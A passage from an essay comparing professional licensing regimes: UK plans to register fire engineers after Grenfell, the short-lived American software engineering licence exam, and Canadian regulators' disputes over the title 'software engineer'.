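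The panel describes the fire engineer as an integrator. The architect would remain responsible for the layout and the structural engineer for the frame, while the fire engineer would be responsible for whether their decisions together make a safe building. This differs from the American rule of responsible charge, because a fire engineer would sign a strategy that depends on decisions by people who do not report to her. The government has not yet defined the fire engineer's accountability, but it says safety must remain a shared responsibility, with legal duties on clients, contractors and building owners too.

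A regulator would set standards of competence and ethics, accredit courses, keep a public register and discipline engineers. It would combine licensing and accreditation, which Parnas treats as the work of separate institutions. The Inquiry wanted an independent body, but the government is also considering whether to expand an existing regulator or professional body.

The route for newcomers would resemble the American one. Candidates would normally take an accredited degree, or an apprenticeship of the same standard, then work for a set period under a regulated fire engineer. After registering, they would have to keep their knowledge up to date.

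Established practitioners would face a stricter test than engineers did in earlier schemes, because the government has decided against grandfathering. Every practising fire engineer, whatever their experience or qualifications, would have to show that they meet the regulator's standards. The government has promised a clear route for doing so, but has not settled what evidence will count.

This should make the register worth more from the start. It also means the regulator cannot fill the register from a membership list, and somebody has to assess the first assessors.

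### What is slowing it down

The UK government first has to create the work that it intends to reserve for licensed fire engineers. In its original response to the Inquiry, the government said that applicants already had to submit a fire safety strategy for a higher-risk building. In September 2026 it admitted that this was wrong. Applicants must provide a great deal of information about fire safety, but not that document. Wyoming's legislators had an easier task in 1907 because applicants for water were already filing maps.

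There are also too few qualified fire engineers. The panel found that accredited courses are limited and unevenly available, that there is no single recognised route into the profession, and that practitioners' knowledge varies widely. It gave no figures for how many competent fire engineers there are or how often their strategies are defective, so the size of the shortage is unclear. But if the law reserved fire strategies for registered engineers before enough people could register, building projects would have to wait for the few who had.

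The government is therefore paying for education before it legislates. It has set aside £13 million for fire engineering, including £6.5 million for the Royal Academy of Engineering to fund more than 200 master's scholarships between 2027 and 2029. Universities had until 3 November 2026 to apply for them. The EPSRC, the main British funder of engineering research, is offering up to £5.9 million more through its Focal award to train doctoral students and design taught courses.

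These students will qualify too late to fill the first register. Someone who starts a one-year master's course in autumn 2027 will qualify in 2032 if she then needs four years of supervised work, as most American engineers do. Her supervisor must be a regulated fire engineer, and there will be none until the register opens. The first registrants will have to be people who practise now, perhaps with some engineers from neighbouring fields.

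The Inquiry wanted the regulator to accredit the new courses, but the courses are expected to begin before the regulator exists. For now, the government has told universities to base their curricula on the Authoritative Statement. Some universities may have to change them when the regulator publishes its own standards.

The boundaries between fire engineering and other jobs are unclear too. A *fire risk assessor* examines an occupied building and reports on its hazards. The Inquiry recommended compulsory certification for assessors, and the government consulted on that separately in the spring of 2026. But the panel also wants fire engineers to review the strategy periodically while a building is in use, which would overlap with the assessors' work. Wilkinson (2026), writing on behalf of the IFE in *Single Construction Regulator*, argues that the two roles need different skills and different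 ways of checking those skills, even though some people do both.

Other fire engineers never write strategies, but check designs for building control bodies, advise fire brigades or help to test products. The panel wants the same standards for all of them, but a law that reserved only the writing of strategies would leave much of their work uncovered. Wilkinson adds that a title cannot show that its holder is competent for a particular job. An engineer who has spent ten years on offices might deserve the title but not be competent to plan a hospital evacuation.

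Ministers also have to decide how many buildings the rule should cover. The panel agreed that the rule should start with higher-risk buildings but wanted the government to consider a wider range, chosen by complexity, use and occupants as well as height. Each extension would require more fire engineers. The government plans to estimate how many before deciding, and may phase the change in. It also has not settled whether the law will apply to the whole United Kingdom or only to England.

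All this makes the end-of-2029 date less definite than it sounds. The government will treat the recommendation to regulate the profession as complete once it has set up the mechanism for doing so. That could happen with very few people on the register, and before the law reserves any fire strategy for registered engineers.

### Building inspectors got there first

The Grenfell fire has already led to one compulsory register, for building inspectors. They check plans and construction work against the Building Regulations, either for a local council or for a private firm that the builder chooses. Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer, reviewed the regulations for the government after the fire and delivered her final report in May 2018. Parliament passed the Building Safety Act in April 2022. The register opened in October 2023, and from 6 April 2024 inspectors in England had to be on it to do the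 work that the Act reserved for them.

The inspectors' deadline came two years after the Act and almost six years after Hackitt's report. On the government's timetable, fire engineers would take a little over five years from the Inquiry's report to the end of 2029, so the two reforms are moving at a similar speed. The inspectors are ahead largely because ministers acted on Hackitt's review without waiting for the Inquiry. If fire engineers also need two years between an Act and a deadline, Parliament will have to pass their law by the end of 2027 to keep to that timetable. The government expects to introduce it in 2027 at the earliest.

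Parliament had less to define for inspectors because they already had a recognised job, with duties that building law had set out for decades. The Act could therefore reserve tasks that councils and private firms were carrying out every day.

Registration still caused trouble. Under the Act, inspectors had to pass an independent assessment of their competence to work unsupervised, and those who had not passed could register only as trainees, however long they had done the job. Shortly before the April deadline many inspectors had not finished their assessments, and the regulator gave those already being assessed another thirteen weeks, until 6 July.

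Shortages have lasted much longer. In a March 2026 press release, *£70m funding to address building safety professional shortages*, UK ministers said that a lack of qualified staff was limiting the supply of new homes. They offered £55 million over three years to train up to 700 new registered inspectors and further train existing ones, many of them to Class 3H, the grade that can inspect higher-risk buildings. The offer came almost two years after registration became compulsory.

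Registration was probably not the only cause, since building control already had an ageing workforce and the Act gave it more to do, but practitioners noticed an effect. In *What to expect from Fire Engineering Reform*, Pells draws on his experience of the inspectors' scheme as a director of the design firm PRP. He expects the market for fire engineers to tighten at first, as some register while others give up the reserved work or leave the industry, and demand for those who remain to grow. PRP has advised the ministry on fire safety and benefits if clients see it as prepared, but his forecast matches what happened to inspectors.

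He advises employers to start collecting evidence of their staff's competence before the law requires it. PRP has paid for qualifications ranging from a course on fire doors to a master's degree in fire engineering, followed by registration with a professional body. Large firms can afford this more easily than consultants who work alone, but without grandfathering both will need the same evidence.

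## Texas and the American examination for software engineers, 1998 to 2019

In 1998 Texas opened its engineering licence to software engineers but did not reserve any software work for them, whereas British ministers intend to reserve fire strategies for licensed fire engineers. In 2013 the state boards introduced a national examination for software engineers, and after five annual sittings only 81 people had taken it.

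### The joint committee of 1993

Nearly every American state has a board with a legal duty to restrict the word "engineer", and by the early 1990s more and more programmers had the job title "software engineer". In *Taking the Lead in Licensing Software Engineers*, Don Bagert (1999) thought a board had been bound to take an interest eventually. By his account, this was partly why the two main American computing societies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society (part of the electrical engineers' institute), set up a joint committee in 1993 to establish software engineering as a profession. Many of the societies' members opposed licensing from the start.

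The committee's work went slowly for four years. In 1998 the societies replaced it with the Software Engineering Coordinating Committee, which they meant to be permanent, according to ACM (2002). The joint work had three main products:

- **A body of knowledge.** By the spring of 1999 a committee had a first draft, known as "Straw Man", of what became the *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge*, or SWEBOK.
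- **A model degree course.** The societies published an undergraduate curriculum in 2004.
- **A code of ethics.** Version 5.2 dates from 1999, according to *Software Engineer Licensing* (2003), a college reading list. It asks software engineers to serve clients and employers in ways "consistent with the public interest".

Software engineers, like American civil engineers, got a code of ethics after a state first licensed them. The software code of ethics was much harder to enforce, because in 1999 a developer outside Texas who broke it had no licence to lose.

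### Forty-four licences in Texas

Texas began restricting the title "engineer" in 1937, after the New London school explosion. By the mid-1990s companies were awarding titles such as "Microsoft Certified System Engineer", which worried the engineering boards, and by 1997 the Texas board was seriously considering a licence for software engineers.

Some board members assumed that software engineering was a branch of electrical engineering. Computer engineering was already treated as one, with accreditation rules almost identical to those for electrical engineering. ABET, which accredits American engineering degrees, had also asked the IEEE, rather than its Computer Society, for advice on software degrees. Electrical engineers might therefore have written most of the rules for both the degree and the licence.

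The board avoided this by appointing an advisory committee from the state's computing community. Its members included Bagert and Dennis Frailey, who co-chaired the societies' joint committee. The board adopted a definition of software engineering that covered financial systems and user interfaces as well as software inside machines. In June 1998, after several months of study, it voted to license software engineers.

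There was no software examination, but Texas could license software engineers without one because legislators had given the board power in 1997 to waive examinations. *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers* (Bagert, 2002) traces the waiver to the North American Free Trade Agreement, since the waiver made licensing easier for Canadian and Mexican engineers. An applicant in any branch of engineering needed at least 12 or 16 years' experience, depending on the degree, and more references from licensed engineers than usual. Texas had made examinations compulsory only in September 1992, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors. The waiver resembled the grandfathering of the 1930s, but the board examined each applicant's record more closely.

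Opponents feared that the licence would drive companies out of the state, but Bagert knew of none that had left. A 1999 bill to halt software licensing, at least temporarily, died in committee. On 14 May 2002, nearly four years after the vote, the board's website listed 44 engineers who specialised in software. They worked for firms such as Compaq, IBM and Motorola, for universities, and for the US Air Force. Most probably did not need a licence for their jobs, since Texas had exempted employees of private industry in 1965 and also exempts federal staff.

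Two professors at Rice University in Houston had feared that the licence would force universities to seek accreditation for software degrees and give up control of what they taught. In *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (2002), they reported with relief that it had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about licensing or accreditation, and former students in Texas software companies told them that the licence was basically invisible there. The only change they recorded at Rice was that their "software engineering" course was now called "software construction".

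### Why the ACM withdrew

The Texas board also wanted help writing examinations, and in April 1999 Bagert reported that both societies had agreed to give it. The ACM changed its mind in May, when its governing council declared licensing "premature" and said it would not solve the problems of software quality and reliability.

An advisory panel had asked the Texas board why it wanted to license software engineers, and the board answered, "To assure the public safety." According to *Not Now, Not Like This* (2000), a defence of the council's vote, the panel then asked whether any test could ensure that the people who passed it would never write a program that endangered the public. Its members agreed that nobody knew how to devise such a test.

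No profession's licence meets that standard. Both engineers whom Missouri punished over the Hyatt Regency walkways had satisfied a licensing board. In *Licensing Software Engineers*, Frailey (1999) made the same point about the ACM's critics of licensing. He conceded that a licence guarantees nothing, but argued that a college degree or a proof that a program is correct doesn't either, and people still value those. Medical licensing doesn't prevent all bad medicine, he wrote, but it improves the odds.

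The panel's better argument was that software had no equivalent of the building code, against which an engineer can check a building's plans before approving them. The ACM also feared that the public would take a licence as an authoritative assurance that its holder could produce reliable software, when the state of knowledge did not justify one.

Some council members also suspected that the engineering boards, which depend on fees, saw software as a growth area at a time when the older branches were attracting relatively fewer people. A minority of the panel thought licensing was inevitable and that the ACM should help do it well, but the council thought helping would look like endorsing licensing.

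The council still wanted to work with the IEEE Computer Society on the body of knowledge. But by June 2000 it had concluded that the coordinating committee was mainly serving the Texas board's request, and it withdrew from the committee. It called the committee's efforts towards licensing "misguided" because the committee assumed that software engineering belonged under the existing Professional Engineer licence. The IEEE continued to support licensing, and from then on it was building an examination that the other society officially opposed.

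### An examination of their own

In 2006 the Texas board began to require every applicant to pass a practice examination, the second of the two tests normally needed for a licence. NCEES, the council of state licensing boards, wrote that this "effectively cut off" software engineers. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) describes the change less starkly, because software engineers could still take the examination for another branch of engineering. In 2009 Texas stopped licensing software engineers altogether to wait for a national examination, according to *A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* (Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton, 2012).

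IEEE-USA, the IEEE Computer Society, the National Society of Professional Engineers and the Texas board formed a consortium to get a licensing examination for software engineers. NCEES would not create an examination unless ten state boards asked for it in writing, and the consortium found ten. The consortium also had to show that software engineering was a distinct discipline with accredited degrees.

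Laplante, a professor of software engineering at Penn State, chaired the committee that developed the examination, though he had published an article against licensing in 2005. A history of American medical licensing, which had provoked similar disputes, helped change his mind.

His committee had to decide what the examination should cover. It followed the method that NCEES uses for other branches:

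1. In September 2010 a group of software professionals listed the tasks and knowledge that a competent software engineer needs. They sorted these into nine areas, from requirements and design to testing, maintenance and safety.
2. Twenty-two people tried out a draft questionnaire.
3. The group emailed the final version to 6,096 addresses, of which 4,386 worked. It asked how important each item was for a newly licensed engineer who had to protect the public, on a scale from 0 to 4.
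4. An item qualified if it averaged at least 2.5, halfway between "of moderate importance" and "important". Of the 48 items of knowledge, 44 did, and the committee added one that had narrowly missed.
5. The committee decided how many questions each area should have.

The examination was an eight-hour, open-book paper of 80 multiple-choice questions. Respondents had wanted a little under 10 per cent of it to cover safety, security and privacy, but the committee raised this to 12 questions, or about 14 per cent.

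The survey was a respectable way to build an examination, but it is weak evidence that the profession agreed on the contents. Only 323 people completed it, about 7 per cent of those it reached. Laplante and colleagues acknowledge that most names came from IEEE lists, that ACM members might have answered differently, and that people who opposed licensing may have ignored the invitation.

The examination was first held in April 2013, fifteen years after the Texas vote. Twelve people took it and six passed, according to *Licensing Professional Software Engineers* (Laplante, 2014). Numbers never rose much, and the first five sittings, through 2017, drew 81 candidates, an average of about 16 a year. In April 2017 the software examination had far fewer first-time candidates than NCEES's other annual examinations.

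| Practice examination | First-time candidates, April 2017 |
|---|---|
| Chemical | 317 |
| Architectural | 90 |
| Industrial and systems | 65 |
| Naval architecture and marine | 55 |
| Agricultural and biological | 37 |
| Software | 15 |

NCEES reviews any examination that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. Its examinations committee considered the software examination in January 2018, saw little prospect of more candidates and recommended ending it. The board of directors agreed in February. According to NCEES, 19 people had registered for the April 2018 sitting. The last sitting was in April 2019. NCEES had previously dropped its aeronautical, manufacturing and ceramics examinations.

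Software engineers can still become Professional Engineers by passing the computer engineering examination. Collins, a member of the IEEE's American licensing committee, recommends this to those who can also pass the fundamentals examination. The computer engineering examination covers software design, operating systems and security, but concentrates on computers embedded in other equipment, so it suits someone who writes code for braking systems better than someone who writes banking software.

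### The task force's objections, two decades on

One of the task forces the ACM appointed in 1999 studied software that can kill people. John Knight and Nancy Leveson led it. The other members were an expert on certifying aircraft software, a vice-president of a medical implant maker, a lawyer who specialised in software testing, and an ethicist. They interviewed licensing officials, regulators and supporters of licensing, and unanimously rejected the Professional Engineer licence. Their case in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* is more careful than the ACM panel's, and enough has happened since 2002 to test much of it.

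In his 2021 article, Parnas argues for licensing and answers several of the task force's objections, though he does not mention it. He thinks most software is "simply terrible" and cites insecure telephones, failed government projects and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which people have blamed on bad software design. The aircraft is a doubtful example, because federal regulators had certified it and a manufacturer's engineers would not have needed a licence anyway. Parnas wants software to acquire the older professions' three institutions, based on an agreed list of capabilities.

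**The fundamentals examination was irrelevant to software engineers.** Applicants for a licence first had to pass an eight-hour test that included chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Knight and Leveson argued that learning these subjects would leave computer science students little time for their own. NCEES offered a specialised afternoon paper only to branches with at least 100 accredited departments, and Knight and Leveson knew of no accredited software engineering degree in the country.

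By 2014 there were 21, so their point about degrees was out of date, but 21 was still far short of 100. Software candidates sat the afternoon paper for electrical and computer engineers, which had questions on circuits and electromagnetics. Laplante replied that the odd topics were a small part of the test, that review courses could teach them, and that someone writing software for a water-treatment plant might need fluid mechanics. In January 2014 NCEES replaced the common morning session with a separate test for each group of branches, and electrical and computer candidates no longer had to answer questions on fluid mechanics. This removed much of the objection but came too late to help, because a graduate who took the new test that year would usually have needed four years' experience before sitting the software paper, which had one sitting left after 2018.

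**There was no agreed body of knowledge.** Knight and Leveson complained in particular that the SWEBOK committee had left out the special knowledge that safety-critical software requires. They also doubted that anyone could agree on the rest, since researchers had scientifically tested few software methods.

Software engineers now have a written body of knowledge in the IEEE Computer Society's SWEBOK guide, which has had full editions in 2004, 2014 and 2024. It grew from ten subject areas to eighteen, and security got its own chapter only in the latest edition. The examination was also a partial answer to the critics, since it included questions on safety. But a committee can write down what practitioners consider important without showing that it produces better software, so Knight and Leveson's doubt about the evidence still stands.

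Parnas rejects the whole approach. He thinks a body of knowledge suits a science, while an engineer must be able to apply knowledge to design something new. He proposes a list of capabilities based on a few abstract principles of lasting value. Accreditors would check whether graduates had these capabilities and let professors choose how to teach them, which partly answers the two Rice professors.

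NCEES took about three years to update an examination, and Knight and Leveson thought software changed too fast for this. They also pointed out that most states granted licences for life and did not require continuing education, so someone who graduated in 1970 could approve safety-critical code without having learned anything since.

The second of these problems has shrunk. Texas has required continuing education since 2005, and Laplante reported in 2014 that most states did. The examination's main headings were requirements, design, construction and testing, which have lasted well. Questions about particular tools would have aged faster. Parnas's abstract principles would help most here, because they should still be true after a candidate's programming language has gone out of use.

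NCEES had adopted multiple choice because candidates challenged the marking of other kinds of question in court. Each question had to have one correct answer and several demonstrably wrong ones, and Knight and Leveson doubted that any reasonable test of skill in safety-critical software could take that form.

The examination did take that form, and nothing that happened afterwards answers the objections. Half of the first candidates failed, so it was not a formality, but nobody checked whether those who passed wrote safer programs. Parnas's scheme makes this problem harder, because it is easier to write a multiple-choice question about a fact than about whether a candidate can divide a large system into parts that other people can safely change. An accredited degree could test that ability through projects over several years, so his scheme would probably depend more on the degree than on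 the examination.

Employers wanted many more developers than they could find, so Knight and Leveson thought nobody would accept a licence that excluded large numbers of them. They expected the test to measure only minimal competence, which would not improve safety-critical software. Earlier computing examinations of this kind had been "widely ignored", and the new one was too.

Parnas would accept the conflict. He expects that almost every developer would need better education and training, and he predicts "bitter opposition" from developers who are doing well, professors who would have to change their courses, and employers who prefer staff whose only duty is to please them. He gives no plan for overcoming it. To those who say licensing violates their rights, he replies that the law already stops them from rewiring other people's houses without an electrician's licence. But rewiring a house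 is a narrow task, and legislators would still need a similarly narrow description of the software they wanted to reserve for licence holders.

Companies and governments produce nearly all safety-critical software, and most states did not require the employees of either to hold licences. Knight and Leveson concluded that licensing would cover consultants and teachers but hardly anyone who wrote the code in an aircraft or a pacemaker.

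This is their strongest objection, and it has held up best. Parnas agrees about the problem but wants legislators to change the law. The task force treated the exemption as a fixed feature of the American system and looked instead to government regulation, technical standards, insurers, and independent inspection of products.

Some of the task force's other objections are weaker. Knight and Leveson asked whether the licence would have to cover coders, testers, project managers and people who use spreadsheets. But in other branches of engineering, as they knew, only the person who authorises a design needs a licence. They also objected that developers would need a licence in each state where their company had offices or sold its software. Engineers who work across state lines already face that problem, and it has not stopped states from licensing them.

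### Why so few people took it

Collins and Laplante emphasise the fundamentals examination as the explanation for the low turnout. Many competent developers had never studied the physics and chemistry in it, and Laplante thought this had probably kept the first sitting small. Tim Miller, the NCEES director of examinations, told NSPE that software graduates were not taking the fundamentals test either, so they were unlikely to reach the second one. His remark does not show whether they found the test too remote from their degree or saw no use for the licence.

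The early years in Texas help to separate these reasons, because from 1998 to 2006 experienced developers there could get a licence without taking any examination. After nearly four years the board had 44 licensed software engineers, or about 11 a year. The examination, offered in at least ten states, drew 16 candidates a year, some of whom failed, so the examinations probably put people off. But even with both tests waived, only a few dozen people had a licence in a state with a large computer industry and a strict law on the title. The comparison is imperfect because the waiver required at least 12 years' experience, which excluded younger developers, and some of the 44 may already have held a licence in another branch.

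Opinion surveys overstated demand for the examination. In one by the IEEE Computer Society, two-thirds of software engineers working in the industry said they supported a licensing examination. They could support it without taking it, and taking it meant months of study for a license that their employers had not asked for.

Employers' indifference certainly mattered. In *Get Software Right*, which calls for restoring the examination, Isaak, a former president of the IEEE Computer Society, describes industry demand for licensed software engineers as "essential". Laplante had heard in 2014 of several companies that wanted licensed staff as a competitive advantage, but evidently too few did. In *‘But Officer, I Was Only Programming at 100 Lines Per Hour!’* (2013), Vint Cerf, then the ACM's president, wondered whether employers would appoint a certified engineer if it reduced their liability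 or their insurance premiums. He had previously thought licensing "a dumb idea", and he still doubted that any test could ensure flawless code.

But employers of chemical engineers can also judge their own staff, and their industry has exemptions too, yet 317 people took the chemical paper for the first time in April 2017. This is probably because some chemical engineers design plants for clients or submit plans to public authorities, so a firm needs at least a few people who can seal a drawing. No software firm had a comparable need. Isaak's own comparison supports this explanation. He asks readers to imagine that the authorities stopped licensing surgeons because too few had taken the test, but surgeons take it because they may not operate without it.

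Laplante had written in 2014 that licensing was already mandatory for certain software engineers in 40 states. He may have been right about what the general engineering statutes required, which cover people who offer engineering services to the public. But in 2012 he and his colleagues had noted that no state except Texas had written laws specifying which software a licence would cover. Miller also attributed the low numbers to the boards' inactivity, saying that if they weren't regulating software engineering, it was "tough to get people to take the exam".

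The main cause therefore seems to be that no software work was reserved for licensed engineers. This explains why employers did not ask for the licence, and why two days of examinations that included chemistry and circuits did not seem worth taking. A better entry test would probably have attracted more candidates, perhaps enough to keep the examination going, but it would not have put licensed engineers in charge of dangerous software.

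Texas might be able to reserve some of that software for licensed engineers without a new statute. *The Texas Engineering Practice Act*, part of the Texas Occupations Code, has an exemption for manufacturers that expressly covers computer software. But the same section allows the board to make a rule that a licensed engineer must design and seal certain products the public uses, if public safety requires it. On paper, the board could demand a seal on the control software for lifts, for example. Its published history mentions no such rule for software.

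## Canada: licensed engineers and the dispute over the title "software engineer"

Several Canadian provinces class some software development as engineering, which only a licensed person may do. They therefore claim, on paper, the power over software that the Texas board has never used. In practice, their regulators have spent most of the past thirty years arguing with universities and technology companies over the use of the word "engineer".

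### The bridge and the surveyors

On 29 August 1907 the southern arm of the nearly finished Quebec Bridge twisted and fell into the St Lawrence River, killing 75 workmen. An inquiry blamed faulty design and inadequate engineering supervision, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Bridge Disasters*. In 1916 a new centre span fell as workers hoisted it, killing 13 more men. In a centenary history for Ontario's regulator, Bigongiari and Sidsworth (2022) say the two collapses prompted many provinces to regulate engineers, though they allow there may have been other causes.

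Most of the other causes are older than the bridge. A bill to regulate civil engineers failed in Ontario in 1881, according to EGM Heritage's *The Engineering Institute of Canada Pre-1920*. Engineers founded the Canadian Society of Civil Engineers in 1887, partly out of annoyance with land surveyors. A surveyor could practise as a civil engineer whether or not he was competent, but an engineer who wanted to survey had to serve an apprenticeship and pass an examination. Surveyors in Ontario also generally earned more. One of the society's early presidents said that proposals for a similar law kept failing because engineers knew that the Institution of Civil Engineers in London had succeeded without legal protection.

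Two provinces regulated engineers before the bridge fell. Manitoba restricted both the title and the work in 1896, but it is unclear whether anyone ever enforced the law. Quebec reserved the title of civil engineer for the society's members in 1898.

Other provinces did not follow soon after 1907, which suggests that the collapse was not the main cause. Manitoba even repealed its law in 1913. Gagnon (1989), reviewing Rodney Millard's history *The Master Spirit of the Age*, describes a long struggle inside the society. Most of the campaigners wanted the standing that doctors and lawyers had, and a prosperous minority who believed in laissez-faire resisted them until the end of the 1910s. Gagnon gives much of the credit for ending the deadlock to French-speaking engineers in Quebec, who won a law that gave engineers control of both title and work from January 1918. The next year the society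 set up a committee to draft a bill for the other provinces, and most of them created engineering associations from 1920 onwards. British Columbia's Legislative Assembly recorded in the preamble to its *Engineering Profession Act* (1920) that it was granting a petition.

The collapse seemed to give engineers a good argument for licensing, which they had wanted since at least 1881. The argument was weakened by the inquiry's findings, which blamed the bridge's principal engineers by name. The most senior, Theodore Cooper of New York, was one of the best-known bridge designers on the continent. Any licensing board would have admitted him, as it would have admitted Bouch or Mulholland.

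Ontario's 1922 Act created an association that controlled the title "registered professional engineer", but anyone could still practise without the title. The association admitted, without examination, people who had practised for five years and applied within a year, and it made similar allowances for engineers who had served overseas in the war. In 1937, after five years of meetings between the association and ministers, the legislature also restricted the work to licensed engineers. Professional Engineers Ontario's *Acts, regulations and laws* attributes this change to failures of bridges and buildings that unskilled people had designed. Mining companies objected, so mining and chemical engineers did not need a licence until the late 1960s.

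The provinces largely left engineers to regulate themselves. In Ontario, licence holders still elect most of the council that governs the profession.

### Memorial University

In December 1996 the Canadian Council of Professional Engineers (CCPE, now Engineers Canada), the umbrella body for the provincial regulators, wrote to universities that taught software engineering, warning them not to mislead the public with the word "engineering". *The Future of Software Engineering in Canada* (Cholewinski, 1997) reports that twenty-eight departments taught some software engineering, many of them computer science departments.

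In 1997 the Canadian Council of Professional Engineers sued Memorial University of Newfoundland, whose computer scientists offered an honours degree in "Computer Science (Software Engineering)". The council relied on its trademarks in "engineer" and "engineering", and argued that people would expect the degree to come from an accredited engineering department. It also argued that software for aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants already fell under the engineering Acts. Computer scientists replied that they had taught the subject for more than twenty years, that the term had an accepted international meaning, and that nobody would mistake a software engineer for a licensed engineer.

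Canadian Consulting Engineer (1999) reports that Memorial then registered its own trademark on "software engineering". In February 1999 the Newfoundland regulator, APEGN, withdrew its consent for the CCPE to evaluate Memorial's ordinary engineering degrees, which threatened engineering students because of a dispute over a course in another faculty.

Some of the regulator's members objected. At a special meeting in May, Dennis Peters, an engineer at Memorial, proposed APEGN's *Motion* (1999), which noted that the council had consulted neither the engineering faculty nor its own subcommittee on software. Peters mostly agreed with the regulator about the name, but argued in *What is the issue?* (1999) that accreditation should be an unbiased assessment of a course's quality and should not depend on whether a university "toes the party line". The Newfoundland Supreme Court ruled in June that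 the association had to accredit the university's engineering courses.

The case about the name seems never to have reached a judgment. In September 1999 the CCPE and the Canadian Information Processing Society (CIPS), which represents computing professionals, formed a panel to settle the dispute. Memorial later gave up the term, but by 2002 the two bodies were deadlocked, according to ITBusiness.ca's *Who are you calling a software engineer?* In another trademark case, the Federal Court of Appeal ruled in 2013 against the CCPE, which had tried to stop a staffing firm from registering "Kelly Engineering Resources", according to Smart & Biggar's *Canadian Council of Professional Engineers fails to prevent registration of engineering mark*.

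### Two sets of accredited degrees

In June 2001 the CCPE's accreditation board approved software engineering degrees for the first time, at McMaster, Ottawa and Western Ontario. The three universities had started the courses within the previous five years and had 36 graduates between them, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Software design moves into engineers' arena* (2001). That September a council set up by CIPS accredited a fourth course, but that course did not qualify its graduates for an engineering licence.

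The panel had tried to prevent this by proposing a joint accreditation body. A committee drafted standards for it, but according to *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*, many computer scientists thought them too strict and the regulators thought them too weak. Staffing was one obstacle, because the engineers' board expected people who taught engineering science and design to be licensed engineers (CCPE 2005), and few computer scientists were.

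Both systems survived, and CIPS still accredits software engineering degrees. The engineers' board had accredited seven software courses by 2005 and later at least fourteen, including one at the University of Calgary. The university's computer science department also had a software engineering degree with the rival accreditation, effective from 2001.

Canada therefore accredited software degrees quickly, as American engineers had done with engineering degrees in the 1930s, but it had two accreditations with different standards. An employer who read "accredited software engineering degree" on an application could not tell whether the degree led to a licence.

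### Parnas and the computer scientists

Parnas had directed the McMaster course, so he had an interest in the outcome, but he blamed both sides. He thought the regulators were so used to physical products that they had failed to notice software replacing them in critical equipment. He thought the computer scientists had treated software engineering as a research subject and opposed all regulation, instead of helping make the licensing criteria sensible.

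Ontario had licensed about 300 engineers who specialised in software by 2002, while Texas had licensed 44. Canada's exams probably explain some of the difference. Graduates of an accredited Canadian course only had to take exams on law and ethics, so they avoided the chemistry and circuits questions that put off American candidates. But most of the 300 had trained in electrical or computer engineering, and few had studied computer science. Parnas thought many of them lacked essential knowledge. Ontario was vouching for people as software specialists without an agreed standard for what a software specialist should know.

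In 2002 Parnas thought the answer was a core body of knowledge that computer scientists would help write. He later rejected this approach.

Other Canadian computer scientists opposed any licence, as the ACM did in the United States. They expected a licensed profession to develop interests of its own, resist new methods and restrict who could teach. They also doubted that one standard could fit people as different as website designers and control-system programmers. Like Knight and Leveson, they objected to licences that lasted for life. They preferred to judge each person's fitness for each task by education, skills, past work and references, and to let the ordinary courts deal with any harm.

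Employers already choose developers this way, and it works reasonably well when the employer suffers the consequences of a bad choice. It does much less for a patient under a radiotherapy machine, who will never see the programmer's references. Parnas argued modestly for licensing on the patient's behalf, writing that a doctor's licence does not guarantee him the best doctor but makes a completely unqualified one very unlikely. The computer scientists' complaint about lifelong licences was fair when they made it, but Ontario changed its rules in 2022 so that it could require continuing education.

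Parnas also insisted that nobody had questioned the computer science department's right to teach what it liked, and that academic freedom was a distraction from a dispute about a name. He was right about the original complaint, but once the regulator had put the university's other degrees at risk, academics had good reason to worry about how it would use its powers.

### Alberta frees the title

In December 2021 the Association of Professional Engineers and Geoscientists of Alberta (APEGA) sued Jobber, an Edmonton company that makes software for running small businesses, after it advertised for software engineers. APEGA also sought an injunction against Getty Images over its Calgary business iStock. Technology companies said that restricting the title made it harder to hire, because competitors elsewhere could use it freely. More than thirty executives wrote to the premier in October 2022,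 and Jobber's chief executive threatened to move the company out of the province.

The government sided with the companies and on 6 November 2023 introduced Bill 7, which exempted the title "software engineer" from the engineering Act. According to Snyder (2023), in *Alberta to exempt software engineers from regulatory oversight, ending long-standing conflict*, the government said this would help a sector that had grown from 1,238 companies in 2019 to 2,800. The sector grew while the restriction was in force, so it is hard to believe that the restriction was a serious obstacle, though some companies may have lost particular recruits because of it.

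Three days later, on 9 November, Justice John Little refused APEGA's injunction. He held that the companies' employees were not practising engineering, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. He also found "no property in the title 'software engineer'" when people using it did not suggest to the public that they were licensed. Global News' *Engineers Canada urges Alberta to reconsider change to rules around 'engineer' title* (2023) reports that he saw no clear breach of the Act that could harm the public and justify an injunction.

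The ruling went further than the bill in one respect. APEGA (2023) feared that it would let unlicensed people use "engineer" in any job title if they avoided "P.Eng." and did no engineering work. The exemption came into force on 7 December, and APEGA appealed the next day, asking the court to consider titles such as "data engineer". In 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal as moot because the legislature had resolved the dispute over "software engineer" and the parties had not argued about any other title. The court was also reluctant to interfere with the minister's new power to exempt more titles, according to Mondaq's *Eye On Regulation* (2024).

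According to the lawyers' summary, the decision arguably left other titles uncertain. APEGA disagrees, because the court treated the judge's wider remarks as inessential to his decision and therefore not binding on later cases. APEGA reads the current law as follows.

| | Someone without a licence in Alberta |
|---|---|
| "Software engineer" | May use the title |
| Other titles, such as "data engineer" | May not, unless the minister exempts them |
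| "Professional engineer" or "P.Eng." | May not use the title |
| Software work that counts as engineering | May not do it |

The last row matters most for safety. In *Notification of Changes to the Engineering and Geoscience Professions Act*, a notice to members, APEGA's chief executive, Nagendran, stressed that people who practise engineering in the technology industry still need a licence, and that their companies still need a permit. APEGA had proposed as a compromise that unlicensed staff put "non-registered" after the title, but the government rejected it.

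Under the test in APEGA's *Regulating Licensed Software Engineers to Protect Public Safety*, software work counts as engineering only if it concerns the public interest and requires engineering principles. A developer could not easily apply that test to her own job. APEGA can investigate an incident only if the work was engineering or the person or company holds its licence.

APEGA also had to explain why "power engineers", who run boilers and similar equipment, may use the word "engineer" without an engineering licence. It replied that they have to pass examinations and follow safety codes, whereas software has no comparable codes. In saying so, APEGA conceded that Alberta has no agreed rules for checking a software engineer's work.

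### British Columbia, Ontario and Quebec

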